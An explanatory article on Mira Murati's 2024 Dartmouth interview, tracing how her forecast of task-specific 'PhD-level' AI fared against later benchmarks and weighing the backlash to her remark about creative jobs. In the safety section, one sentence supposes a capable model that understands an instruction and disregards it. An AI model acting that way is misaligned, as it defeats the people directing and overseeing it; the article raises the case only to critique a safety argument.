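# Mira Murati's 2024 Dartmouth interview: the "PhD-level intelligence" forecast and the remark about creative jobs

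## The June 2024 conversation at Dartmouth

On 8 June 2024 Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, gave a public interview at Dartmouth College in Hanover, New Hampshire. Two short passages became news. Murati forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) would reach PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks in about a year and a half, or around December 2025. She also said that AI may eliminate some creative jobs, and that perhaps those jobs should not have existed if the work they produced was not very good.

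Murati was born in Albania in 1988 and graduated from Dartmouth's Thayer School of Engineering in 2012. She later worked at Tesla, where the company's work on self-driving cars first interested her in AI, according to Golec (2024), in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*, the engineering school's report of the talk. After two years at a start-up called Leap Motion, she joined OpenAI in 2018 and became its chief technology officer in 2022. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and replaced him with Murati, who ran the company for three days. Brice (2024), in *OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati is stepping down*, writes that Murati had reportedly warned the board of "a race to the bottom on safety", but that she eventually supported Altman's return.

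Dartmouth Engineering's official notice, *AI Everywhere*, lists the event as "AI Everywhere: Transforming Our World, Empowering Humanity", with overflow seating for people who had not registered. About 200 people attended. Jeffrey Blackburn, a Dartmouth trustee and for many years an Amazon executive, interviewed Murati. The event took place just after the engineering school's investiture ceremony, and Murati received an honorary degree at Dartmouth's commencement the next day.

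The conversation was friendly, and at least one student thought it was too friendly. In *OpenAI's Mira Murati has it all wrong*, published in the student newspaper, Will Elliott (2024) wished that Blackburn had asked what "PhD-level intelligence" means. He also reminded readers that AI executives on a stage speak "in both an educational and a sales capacity". Blackburn did get Murati to put a date on her forecast, and he raised the subject of faked videos. But Elliott was right to want a definition, because the forecast is hard to check without one, even with a date.

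### The technology in mid-2024

OpenAI's products use generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video after training on large amounts of existing work. The text products run on large language models. Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), the transcript of a talk about the company, explains how these work. Engineers train a very large neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, on one task, guessing the next word of a text from the words before it. Training adjusts the connections until the guesses are as accurate as possible. A network that guesses well can write by adding one likely word after another.

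GPT-3, from 2020, and GPT-4, from 2023, were two generations of such models, and Murati measured progress by the difference between them. GPT-3 wrote fluent paragraphs but easily lost coherence. GPT-4 could pass many examinations meant for people. Even Elliott, no admirer, granted that OpenAI's models had gone in a few years from near babble to a score of 1410 out of 1600 on the SAT, the American college admissions test. A slightly newer version, GPT-4o, had come out the month before the talk. Elliott asked it for an ode to Planck's equations in the manner of the poet Pablo Neruda, a request Murati had once put to GPT-3 in an essay. He thought GPT-4o's poem was worse than GPT-3's. It used "dance" as a figure of speech three times in a few rhyming stanzas, whereas Neruda would have written free verse.

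DALL-E makes pictures from a written description, and Sora does the same for video. Sora was the tool most relevant to film when Murati talked about AI and film work. OpenAI had demonstrated it in February 2024 but had not yet opened it to the public. It could generate clips of up to a minute. Elliott reports that early users compared it to a slot machine because the same instruction given twice produced quite different results. A filmmaker could not cut back and forth between shots and keep the same characters in the same place and light, and every shot needed laborious repair with visual effects.

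Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that every model attempts under the same conditions. People can often take these tests too, which gives a human score for comparison. Elliott mentioned one with 448 multiple-choice questions that its makers called "Google-proof", meaning that a web search should not be enough to answer them. This benchmark is GPQA, a science test written by experts. He suspected that "PhD-level" meant little more than a higher score on it.

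### The rest of the talk

Much of the conversation covered topics other than PhD-level intelligence and creative jobs. Murati started with history, noting that AI as a field began at Dartmouth, at a conference in 1956. She credited the field's recent progress to better neural networks combined with more data and computing power.

When Blackburn asked which industries AI would affect most, she answered "Everything." Golec's report makes clear that she meant cognitive work above all and expected the physical world to take somewhat longer. She was much less definite about employment. *AI could kill creative jobs* (Lake, 2024) quotes her as saying "I'm not an economist" and reports that she expected some jobs to go and others to appear. She considered "strictly repetitive" jobs, which did nothing to advance creativity or problem-solving, the most exposed. She also admitted that "we don't really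 understand the impact" AI will have on jobs, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI CTO* (2024).

Murati discussed the creative industries when asked whether OpenAI's tools could write scripts and make films. "It certainly can do that as a tool," she replied, according to NBC Connecticut. She expected people to collaborate with it and become more creative, and said the tools would "lower the barrier" for anyone to think of themselves as creative. She made the remark about creative jobs in this part of the conversation, among mostly cheerful predictions.

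She also described a future with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. Dixit (2024), in *Some creative jobs may go away*, quotes her on systems that will "connect to the internet, talk to each other" and do tasks together, or work alongside people. The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields* presents agents as one of the main drivers of progress she foresaw. She also hoped for very high-quality education, ideally free, in any language.

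Murati said that capability and safety are not separate domains: "They go hand-in-hand." She argued that a smarter system is easier to direct because it will understand when told not to do certain things. This is plausible where a model does harm because it has not grasped what its users want. It does not help with a model that understands an instruction and disregards it, or with a person who directs a capable model towards something harmful. Murati addressed misuse separately, calling for regulation of the most advanced systems, where the potential for harm is high, and conceding that the risk of misuse will never be zero. She also said that developers have to build safeguards "alongside the technology and actually in a deeply embedded way", which sounds like much more work than giving a model instructions. The Decoder took her to be talking mostly about present problems such as misinformation.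 It added that OpenAI had recently disbanded its team for the safety of superhuman AI, and that former employees were criticising the company's safety practices.

Blackburn raised the problem of misinformation, citing a fake video in which the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, appeared to surrender. Murati accepted responsibility for how people use OpenAI's technology, but said governments, the media and society at large shared it. She proposed releasing systems to a slowly growing pool of users and learning from what they report. She thought ChatGPT's most significant effect was perhaps giving the public a sense of what AI can do and of its risks.

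Elliott focused on a different admission, that turning AI into useful products is "very, very difficult". Murati had seen companies struggle to build anything on an impressive model. Elliott concluded that OpenAI had "a solution without a problem". That goes further than what Murati said, though one of her remarks gives it some support. She said people often asked her what the technology was good for, and she answered, "Everything. So just try it."

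Joy Buolamwini, a researcher who wrote *Unmasking AI*, asked about creative workers whose work was used to train AI models without their consent. Murati replied that OpenAI gives people a lot of control over their data and lets users remove it from the training set. The company was also experimenting with ways to pay people for data they contribute. But a control inside OpenAI's products mostly helps people who use those products, and Buolamwini had asked about people whose work OpenAI might have collected from elsewhere.

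### Why artists already distrusted OpenAI

By June 2024 this dispute over consent was more than a year old. Hollywood's screenwriters had gone on strike in May 2023 and its actors in July. Both unions demanded limits on how studios could use AI, and both won some. Pay from streaming was at least as large an issue, so Lake's description of the strikes as being about AI is too narrow. In April 2024 more than 200 musicians, including Billie Eilish and Nicki Minaj, signed an open letter against what they called the "predatory use of AI" in music. They accused some of the largest companies of training models on musicians' work without permission.

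In a March 2024 interview about Sora, The Wall Street Journal had asked Murati whether OpenAI trained the video generator on YouTube videos. According to the newsletter Disconnect, she looked confused and then said she wasn't sure. The answer was damaging for the technology chief of the company that built Sora, because either she did not know what it had been trained on or she preferred not to say. Artists who suspected that OpenAI had taken their work could find support in both explanations.

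In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew one of ChatGPT's voices after the actress Scarlett Johansson objected that it sounded like her. She had earlier turned down Altman's request to voice the product, and OpenAI maintained that the voice belonged to a different actress. At Dartmouth Murati treated the episode as a reminder that things can get messy when computers sound like real people. The journalist Kara Swisher raised it with her again in front of an audience in Washington, in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati on ScarJo Controversy, Sam Altman & Disinfo Fears*. Apple had meanwhile angered artists with an advertisement that showed a machine crushing artistic tools to make way for an iPad, and had apologised for it. OpenAI had no part in the advertisement, but Disconnect saw the same attitude in it, and the timing was bad for anyone from a technology company who wanted to talk about creative jobs.

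### From the lecture room to X

The talk took place on 8 June, as shown by Dartmouth's notice and by Golec's report of 10 June, which puts it on the previous Saturday. Several news reports give a later date. NBC Connecticut, in a story from CNBC, dates it to 19 June, and PYMNTS's *AI Leading to New Tools, Job Cuts in Creative Industries* repeats this. On 21 June Know Your Meme's *OpenAI's Mira Murati Says AI May Kill Some Jobs* (2024) placed the talk "two days ago", and a day later Dixit had her visiting Dartmouth "this week". The confusion probably comes from the recording. No Film School's *OpenAI’s CTO Says “Some Creative Jobs Maybe Will Go Away”* mentions that Dartmouth Engineering had uploaded it to YouTube "a few days ago", so 19 June is apparently the day the video appeared. The mistake doesn't affect the forecast, because eighteen months from either date ends in December 2025.

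Golec's article opens with the PhD-level prediction but leaves out the jobs remark, reporting only that Murati could not predict exactly how jobs would change. The outcry did not begin until the video was online and an X account called @tsarnick had posted short extracts. On 20 June it posted the forecast with a caption saying that "the next gen", due for release in a year and a half, would be PhD-level. Murati had spoken of intelligence for specific tasks, but the caption presented her forecast as a product launch. Larsen (2024), in *GPT-5 will have ‘Ph.D.-level’ intelligence*, then named the product in his headline, although he noted further down that Murati had limited her claim to some tasks.

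The same account's clip of the jobs remark was spreading by 21 June. Global Nerdy's *OpenAI CTO says "maybe some creative jobs shouldn't exist"* places the remark at about 29 minutes and 30 seconds in the full recording, roughly halfway through. Few people who saw the clip are likely to have watched the half-hour before it. Many reports also quoted only the first part of the sentence. Lake and Dixit both end the quotation before the condition about quality. NBC Connecticut, Disconnect and Elliott all print the condition in identical words, which is good evidence that Murati said it.

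The week the clips spread, Murati also spoke at Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's festival of creativity. Fox Business' *OpenAI CTO says AI may fill some creative industry jobs* reports that she again talked there about collaboration between people and AI.

### Murati's departure from OpenAI

On 25 September 2024, less than four months after the Dartmouth talk, Murati announced that she was leaving OpenAI to "create the time and space to do my own exploration". The company had just released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers, and a feature for spoken conversation. In her farewell note, Murati called the two releases "the beginning of a new era in interaction and intelligence". Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, announced the same day that they were leaving too. Altman said that the three had decided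 independently.

In February 2025 Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab, with Zoph among the founding team. By July investors had put in about $2 billion, at a valuation of $12 billion. In December 2025, when her forecast came due, the company's only product was Tinker, a tool that lets customers adapt other developers' models. Murati was still chief executive in June 2026, when she discussed the future of human-AI interaction with Bloomberg's Emily Chang in *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026). The company released its first AI model, Inkling, the following month.

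## The forecast of PhD-level intelligence and how it turned out

Murati made the forecast while describing how quickly OpenAI's models had improved. She said systems like GPT-3 "were maybe toddler-level intelligence" and systems like GPT-4 were "more like smart high-schooler intelligence". She expected "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks" to come "in the next couple of years". Blackburn asked whether she meant within the next year. Murati nodded, according to Larsen. The Decoder quotes her as then saying, "A year and a half, let's say."

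Murati's "let's say" suggests that the figure was rough. She also limited the claim by saying that current systems were "already human-level in specific tasks" but that "in a lot of tasks, they're not". She was comparing AI with people one task at a time, and she forecast that in some tasks it would rise from the level of a bright pupil to that of someone with a doctorate.

### How the press turned it into a forecast about GPT-5

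Murati did not name GPT-5 in the exchange, and Golec does not mention it in the engineering school's report. Larsen's headline did name it, and Larsen worked out that the model might not appear until late 2025 or early 2026. Larsen expected this to disappoint some readers, since early rumours had pointed to a release in late 2023.

People understandably took Murati's forecast to be about GPT-5, because she had described progress through GPT-3 and GPT-4. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had also recently predicted that the next generation of models would be able to pass PhD exams. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about four months before the forecast date, so her remark was a poor guide to when it would come out. Naming GPT-5 also made the forecast sound broader, because a headline saying that GPT-5 will have PhD-level intelligence omits the limit to "specific tasks".

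### What "PhD-level" could mean

The comparison with school levels doesn't give the definition Elliott wanted, because there is no agreed scale from toddlers through high-school pupils to people with PhDs. GPT-3 could write paragraphs but couldn't do many things that any toddler can, such as find a toy in a room. A PhD is also an odd choice for the top of such a scale, because universities award it for original research on a narrow subject, and it is weak evidence of how good its holder is at anything else.

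The phrase could reasonably mean at least three things: that an AI system can answer exam questions as well as people with PhDs do, that it can carry out limited pieces of research of the kind a PhD scientist does at work, or that it is a dependable expert on whatever anyone asks. The first two fit what Murati said because they concern specific tasks. The third does not, but OpenAI later advertised something very like it, which is why the phrase has attracted much of its criticism.

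### Answering expert exam questions

GPQA, the benchmark Elliott had in mind, covers biology, chemistry and physics. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing gives about 25%. Its hardest subset, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions. In *Benchmarking Agentic AI Synthesis*, Uzwyshyn gives scores of 65% to 74% for PhD experts in their own fields and about 34% for non-experts, even with half an hour of web searching. That gap is the reason for using the test here, since it separates people who know a field from people who are good at looking things up.

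OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA when the benchmark was released in November 2023, and uses 70% as the expert baseline. GPT-4, which Murati compared to a "smart high-schooler", thus scored much closer to non-experts with a search engine than to experts.

That changed in September 2024, three months after the Dartmouth talk, when OpenAI released o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond with one answer per question, and 78.0% when it answered each question 64 times and only its most common answer counted. OpenAI also recruited people with PhDs to answer the same questions, and o1 was the first model to beat them.

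The single-answer scores differ a great deal by subject:

| GPQA Diamond | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% |
| All questions | 50.6% | 77.3% |

o1 came out ahead of the experts mainly because of its physics score. In chemistry and biology it scored a little under the experts' 70%, although that baseline covers all three subjects together, and experts, like o1, may find some subjects harder than others. OpenAI warned that the result did not make o1 "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only better at some problems a person with a PhD should be able to solve. That is close to what Murati had forecast.

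If "PhD-level" means performance on exam questions, the forecast came true about fifteen months early. Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer in the months before o1 came out, and she may have known how well the work was going. If she did, either her estimate of a year and a half was cautious or she was thinking of something harder than multiple-choice questions.

In December 2024, after leaving OpenAI but before the forecast date, Murati said that AI systems already performed at PhD level in many domains. This was a broader claim than her forecast of PhD-level intelligence for "specific tasks", and o1's results supported it much better in physics than in biology.

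By the forecast date, models were scoring above 90% on this test. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported 92.4% on GPQA Diamond for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 93.2% for the more expensive Pro version, without tools. Five months later, Uzwyshyn listed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 94.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 94.2%. The test no longer separates the best models, because their scores are all close to the maximum.

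It is less clear how well the test measures what it takes to earn a PhD. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *FrontierScience* that benchmarks like GPQA largely test whether a model can retrieve knowledge and recognise familiar concepts. Doctoral students earn the degree for research, though they may also have to pass exams.

### Doing bounded research tasks

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI built a benchmark meant to be closer to research, and the company published it in the month the forecast came due. FrontierScience-Research has 60 tasks, 20 each in physics, chemistry and biology. Doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors wrote them. Each task is a self-contained problem that might come up during a research project and would take a researcher at least three to five hours. One chemistry task concerns phthalocyanines, a family of dyes. The model has to explain how changing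 certain nitrogen atoms in the nickel version alters its electronic structure, the light it absorbs and its reactivity, and how a chemist could make the changes.

Such questions have no single correct answer, so each comes with a ten-point rubric listing what a good answer should contain. In OpenAI's worked example, an answer to the dye question earned a full point for explaining why the traditional synthesis gives chemists so little control, half a point for describing one kind of spectrum, and nothing for the reaction that avoids this problem of control. Another model, GPT-5, grades the answers, and an answer needs seven points to pass. The benchmark score is the share of answers that pass, averaged over 30 runs, so an answer with six points counts the same as one with zero.

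GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-5 tied for the best score, 25%. Longer reasoning time had raised GPT-5.2's score from 18% to 25%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's newest model when Murati spoke, scored less than 1%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*.

The figure does not show that AI was a quarter of the way to PhD level when the forecast came due, because there is no human score to compare it with. Wang and colleagues list this among the benchmark's limitations and leave a human baseline to future work. The scientist who wrote a task could presumably pass it, but the tasks are so specialised that a good chemist from another branch of chemistry might well fail. The figure probably also understates how well the models would do on ordinary research problems of this size. The researchers threw out or rewrote tasks on which OpenAI's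 own models did well, and they tested the models without web access, which working scientists rely on.

The 25% score therefore doesn't establish whether GPT-5.2 was above or below PhD level, but it does show that the model could complete some tasks of this kind and failed most of them. Murati's forecast requires success only at specific tasks, so even this uneven performance gives it some support.

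A more impressive result came that month, when OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro an open problem in statistical learning theory. The problem was whether collecting more data always reduces the average error of an estimate. Earlier work had found surprisingly simple cases where extra data increases the error, but nobody had settled one of the most basic cases, data that follow a bell curve with a known centre and an unknown spread. The researchers supplied no outline or intermediate steps. The model produced a proof that more data always helps in this case, and outside experts checked it. The model then extended the result to higher dimensions.

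Proving something new is much closer to the work that earns a doctorate than scoring well on GPQA is. But OpenAI chose this example to publicise its model, and one success is little evidence of how often such attempts fail. The company added that these systems "are not independent researchers" and still needed experts to verify their output.

Results since then have been much stronger. In August 2026 the developer Apodex reported a score of 63.3 on FrontierScience-Research for a team of AI agents. This score isn't directly comparable with the 25%, because several agents with access to outside sources have advantages over a single model without browsing. But the increase is too large to attribute confidently to the set-up alone, and better models very likely explain part of it.

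The most striking evidence comes from physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. They estimate that a world expert in the right area could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, and that experts in neighbouring areas would need much longer. When GPT-6 Astra could search the web and write and run programs, it got the right final answer to 49 of the 50, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Without web search, it got 46 right.

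One problem deals with a string-shaped black hole in four dimensions. An earlier paper solved a similar problem in five dimensions. A solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them numerically, taking care at points where the numerical method can break down. Suvrat Raju, who co-wrote the earlier paper, needed about a day, starting from his own calculations. Two weaker AI systems found the paper but used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, a mistake an expert would have spotted.

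Chandra and colleagues did not have a group of physicists attempt all 50 problems, and probably no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. But on several problems, Astra was right where the experts who contributed them were wrong. The team had at first marked Astra's answers to these problems as wrong, then checked with the contributors and found subtle errors in the supplied solutions. Each system had only one run at the full set, and some contributors had used AI when working out their solutions, but neither limitation seems likely to make 49 out of 50 a poor result.

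The problems are what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known techniques to extend a known result. Supervisors often give such problems to new doctoral students, but the team now advises against assigning them as a way to get an original result. This makes the benchmark an unusually good match for "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks". The benchmark doesn't cover the earlier part of research, deciding what is worth calculating. In the team's experience, agents have poor taste in problems and are bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when the original proves too hard. The team has no measurements to support this impression.

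By then, AI's work in mathematics was well beyond the level of a typical thesis. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents had solved important open problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems.

Progress is uneven across subjects, however. *PLE* (Physical-Engineering's Last Exam, 2026) contains 85 engineering tasks, on which GPT-6 Astra averaged only 48.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 50.6%, but it also marked the answers against the rubrics. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tested slightly older models on complete scientific workflows. The best pass rate was 60% in quantum chemistry and 38% in molecular dynamics. In analytical chemistry, one system passed 4% of the tasks and the others passed none, even though partial-success scores reached 87.6. The models evidently did most of each job correctly but got something wrong, which for a laboratory may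 be little better than failing outright.

For bounded research tasks, the forecast was partly right at the forecast date, and it is now clearly right for calculations in theoretical physics. Analytical chemists have good reason to be less impressed.

### Being a dependable expert in any field

When Sam Altman introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, he said using it was like talking to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything, in any area you need". His claim was much bolder than Murati's because he didn't limit it to specific tasks and was describing a product people could use that day.

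Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected at a conference the following month to competitors describing current systems as "PhD intelligences". "I think that's a nonsense," he said, according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025). He argued that a system with general intelligence should perform at PhD level in every area, whereas chatbots could still make simple mistakes in high-school maths and counting if someone phrased the question in a certain way. He also thought they could not yet come up with a new hypothesis of their own.

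Hassabis runs one of OpenAI's main rivals, so he had an interest in casting doubt on its advertising. Tangermann, in *CEO of DeepMind Points Out the Obvious*, notes that Google's own models had similar faults. But Hassabis's criticism did not depend on whose model was better, and anyone could check it by asking a chatbot to count things.

Hassabis's remark does not count against Murati's forecast, though people have used it against "PhD-level" claims in general. He also said that the systems "have some capabilities that are PhD level", which is more or less what she had forecast, and he said it as a competitor, three months before her forecast was due to come true. Unlike Altman, she had never promised an expert in anything, and she had told the Dartmouth audience that there were many tasks in which AI was not at human level.

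His point about consistency has held up better than his examples. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions are in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants, so that a model cannot do well by happening to get one version right.

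On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Small error rates add up quickly. If a system is right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it will get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time.

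Kelly and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, found that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. The high-school maths that Hassabis complained about is therefore no longer the main weakness, though models still miscount objects in photographs.

The benchmark probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in testing, so these are easy questions of a kind that AI is known to get wrong. People would also make some mistakes if they had to answer many similar questions. But a physicist who can find an error in a colleague's calculation can nearly always read a sign, so an employer doesn't think to check. AI models can still succeed at the harder kind of task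 and fail at the easier kind. Altman's description of an expert in anything was wrong about GPT-5 and is still too generous to the models of late 2026.

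## The remark about creative jobs, the objections and Murati's reply

Murati's remark about creative jobs also made news. "Some creative jobs maybe will go away," she said, "but maybe they shouldn't have been there in the first place". She qualified this with "if the content that comes out of it is not very high quality".

The condition about quality limits her criticism to jobs that produce poor work, and the repeated "maybe" makes even that tentative. Without the condition, she seems to be saying that any creative job AI can take was a mistake. Even Vishal Mathur's (2024) Hindustan Times column *You may disagree with Mira Murati, but she has a point* left it out, whereas Windows Central kept it in its headline. The condition makes the remark more reasonable but also more personal, because anyone who loses work to AI can take it as a judgment on the quality of their work.

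### The question Murati was answering

Dixit says the question was about AI taking people's jobs, while NBC Connecticut says it was about scripts and films. NBC Connecticut's account fits the rest of the evidence better. Murati's reply that AI could do that "as a tool", which Dixit also quotes, makes sense as an answer about scripts but not about lost jobs. Fox Business quotes her calling AI "a collaborative tool, especially in the creative spaces" just before the remark, and PetaPixel places her general comments on employment later in the recording. Murati therefore most likely brought up job losses herself while talking about films.

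This counts slightly against her, because nobody had pressed her into a clumsy answer. But she had been predicting that AI would make people more creative, and mentioning that some would lose work was more candid than leaving it out.

Murati admitted in her later comments that nobody yet understood the overall effect on jobs. Lake quotes her as saying that the first step was to help people understand what the systems can do and "integrate them in their workflows", and then to start forecasting the impact. In that order, companies would adopt the tools before anyone had estimated the effect on their staff.

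### The argument in four premises

Murati was speaking off the cuff and did not set out a formal argument, but her comments contain one:

1. AI will remove some creative jobs.
2. The jobs it removes will be ones that produce poor work.
3. Jobs that produce poor work perhaps should not have existed.
4. Creative people will gain from using AI as a tool.

The claim that some jobs should not have existed is a value judgement, so employment figures cannot settle it, though evidence can support or undermine the other claims, which are predictions. Murati never said outright that AI would remove only the jobs with poor output, but her argument depends on something like that. If AI also removes jobs that produce good work, her remark gives no reason to accept those losses.

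The value judgement is the weakest part of the argument. A job can become unnecessary without ever having been a mistake. Telephone companies employed operators because calls once had to be connected by hand, and automatic exchanges did not show that the companies had been wrong to hire them. Similarly, a shop that wanted a leaflet in 2015 had to pay somebody to design it, and even a mediocre leaflet was useful for telling people when the shop was open.

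Poor work is also a reason to want better work, but replacing the worker doesn't by itself improve the work. If AI makes an equally mediocre leaflet for less money, the shop saves money and the designer loses a fee, but the leaflet is no better. The remark would be easier to defend if AI did the job better than the people it replaced. TechRadar's *Some creative jobs maybe will go away*, a June 2026 retrospective, took the remark to imply that it would, but Murati's condition covers only the quality of the existing work.

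Some jobs should not exist. Writing fake product reviews for pay is one of them, because the reviews do harm, and nobody need regret its end even if the writers need the money. The same argument doesn't apply to writing a dull leaflet, which does no harm.

### The objections

The reaction on X was mostly angry, although Know Your Meme noted some agreement among people interested in technology. Murati was compared to Lord Farquaad, the villain in *Shrek*, who calls other people's deaths a sacrifice he is willing to make. Several critics had more substantial objections.

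Boris Eldagsen, a photographer who turned down a Sony World Photography Award in 2023 because he had made his winning picture with AI, replied that most of what people make is not of high quality, yet it pays the rent. He uses AI himself, so his objection is hard to dismiss as fear of the technology. He is also right that Murati's words cover most work, because "not very high quality" includes average work as well as bad work, and most people in any occupation are near the average. Few people think that an average worker, such as the cook at an ordinary restaurant, should never have had a job.

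Elliott similarly argued that Murati was confusing how well people do a job with whether the job is worth having. A studio that gets weak scripts may still need a writer, and it can give the current one more time or hire a better one. Elliott also suspected that Murati was "setting out cushions" to make future layoffs easier to justify. He gave no evidence of this, and the remark angered so many people that it would have been a poor way to do that.

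His other objection was that OpenAI had built its models from the work of people in creative jobs. He wrote that when someone who builds such models says some of those jobs shouldn't have existed, it is like a person wishing their parents had never been born. Velasco reports in *OpenAI CTO Says AI Could Kill Creative Jobs* that many others raised the same point. The comparison is a little unfair, because Murati was talking about only some creative jobs. But developers train these models on enormous amounts of text and pictures, most of which cannot be very good, so OpenAI has probably profited from the jobs Murati had doubts about.

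Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes critically about technology companies, called the remark a declaration of war on creative labour. He argued that managers accept mediocre output. Disconnect similarly said that many companies do not care whether AI matches human artists as long as it reduces labour costs. "War" implies an intention to do harm, and nothing Murati said supports that. The point about managers is much stronger, because it undermines the prediction that AI will remove the jobs with poor output. Clients weigh the result against the price, so a skilled illustrator can lose a commission to worse pictures if the client thinks they will do.

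Another critic, Dare Obasanjo, doubted that AI would replace only certain kinds of jobs. "Killing jobs is the end goal," he wrote in a post that Joe McKendrick quoted in Forbes. This is unfair to OpenAI, whose charter commits it to benefiting all of humanity. But the charter also describes the company's goal as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, so if OpenAI succeeds, the jobs that produce poor work may be only the first to disappear.

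Disconnect also asked who would judge what is "not very high quality". It doubted that technology executives could see the use of critical or uncommercial art, and noted that plenty of AI-generated pictures would also fail the test. Murati did not propose that OpenAI should judge. In practice the people who pay for the work will decide, which does little to reassure artists whose work few people want to pay for at first.

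Giovanni Colantonio attacked the claim that AI makes people more creative. "You literally aren't creating," he wrote on X. "A machine creates the thing for you." Elliott agreed, comparing imagination to a muscle that wastes away without exercise. They have a good case against someone who types a request and keeps the first result. But directing a film is creative work, even though the director usually doesn't build the sets or compose the music. Whether someone using AI is creating anything depends on how many of the decisions they make.

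### The post of 22 June

Two weeks after the talk, Murati expanded on the remark in a post on X, which 80 Level's *AI is Going to Kill "Some Creative Jobs", According to OpenAI's CTO* quotes at length. She compared AI with spreadsheets, which "changed things for accountants and bookkeepers". She said AI can write online ads and make "generic images and templates". She distinguished "temporary creative tasks" from those that add "lasting meaning and value to society". She argued that if AI took over the "repetitive or mechanistic" parts of creative work, artists could stay in control of their vision and concentrate on the most important parts.

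Murati's post is better than her original remark in two ways. Velasco complained that Murati had not explained which jobs she meant, and the post at least gives examples. The post also discusses tasks, which someone can hand over and still have a job, whereas at Dartmouth Murati had talked about whole jobs.

But work can be "repetitive" or "temporary" without being of "poor quality". A calligrapher may write 200 wedding place cards beautifully, and a good newspaper cartoon is still out of date within days. A reader could therefore agree with what the post says about repetitive tasks and still reject Murati's earlier remark about jobs with poor output.

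Murati had expressed the idea behind the new test before the criticism. In an interview with Fast Company Middle East, probably from early 2023, she said she expected many of the lost jobs to involve repetitive cognitive tasks, and she said much the same at Dartmouth. The post may therefore accurately describe what she believed all along, in which case her words about quality were a slip. Her critics were still right to object to those words.

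The post also drew a new objection from 80 Level, which took it to mean that anything short of a museum-quality masterpiece deserves no protection from AI. Murati didn't say that, but she had contrasted online ads and generic images with work of lasting value, and many artists make their living from such ads and images.

The spreadsheet comparison does not answer the complaint about training, because developers did not build spreadsheets by collecting accountants' ledgers. It also does not address Eldagsen's point about rent, since artists who lose paid routine work have less money to live on, even if they have more time for their own vision.

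### The case for the remark

Mathur argued mainly that change is coming whether people like it or not. He was sure that companies would experiment with tools costing a fraction of a salary, though he did not know which creative jobs would go and thought the change might be temporary. His example was a film for the toy retailer Toys "R" Us, partly generated with Sora, about the company's founder as a boy. Mathur did not approve of everything AI companies did, and he hoped for some regulation of how they use artists' data. His column supports the prediction that AI will remove some jobs, but a loss can be inevitable and still regrettable, so the column does not support the judgement that those jobs should never have existed.

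Deepa Subramaniam, a vice president at the software company Adobe, made an argument that better supports Murati's remark when McKendrick interviewed her a few months before the talk. She pointed out that software had taken over rote calculation in engineering, and that the profession had grown as engineers moved on to harder problems. She expected something similar in marketing, where people think of a campaign once and then have to adapt it for many languages and cultures. Adobe sells AI image tools, so she had a reason to be optimistic, but adapting campaigns in this way is tedious work.

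Her example suggests a stronger argument than Murati or Mathur made. Resizing the same banner for a fortieth country uses little of a designer's ability and produces nothing to be proud of. Designers did it because businesses needed the banners and had no other way to get them. It would have been better if machines had always done this work and businesses had paid designers to design. On this reading, Murati's "shouldn't have been there" is a complaint about what people had to do for a living, not an insult to the people who did it.

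That argument is persuasive about the drudgery, but it assumes that someone will pay the designers for better work once the banner work is gone. The growth of engineering is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a profession can grow without giving new jobs to the people who used to do its calculations.

### A junior illustrator

A junior illustrator might spend three days a week drawing templates, such as borders for greeting cards and icons for small companies' websites. The work is adequate and pays the rent. On the other two days, the illustrator practises drawing people, hoping to illustrate books.

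The template job perhaps should not have existed by the standard Murati gave at Dartmouth, because the borders are not very good. Under the standard in her post, AI should take over the templates and free the illustrator for higher-level work, but no publisher will pay this illustrator for that work yet. Without the templates, the illustrator has to find other work for three days a week, and it will probably involve less drawing.

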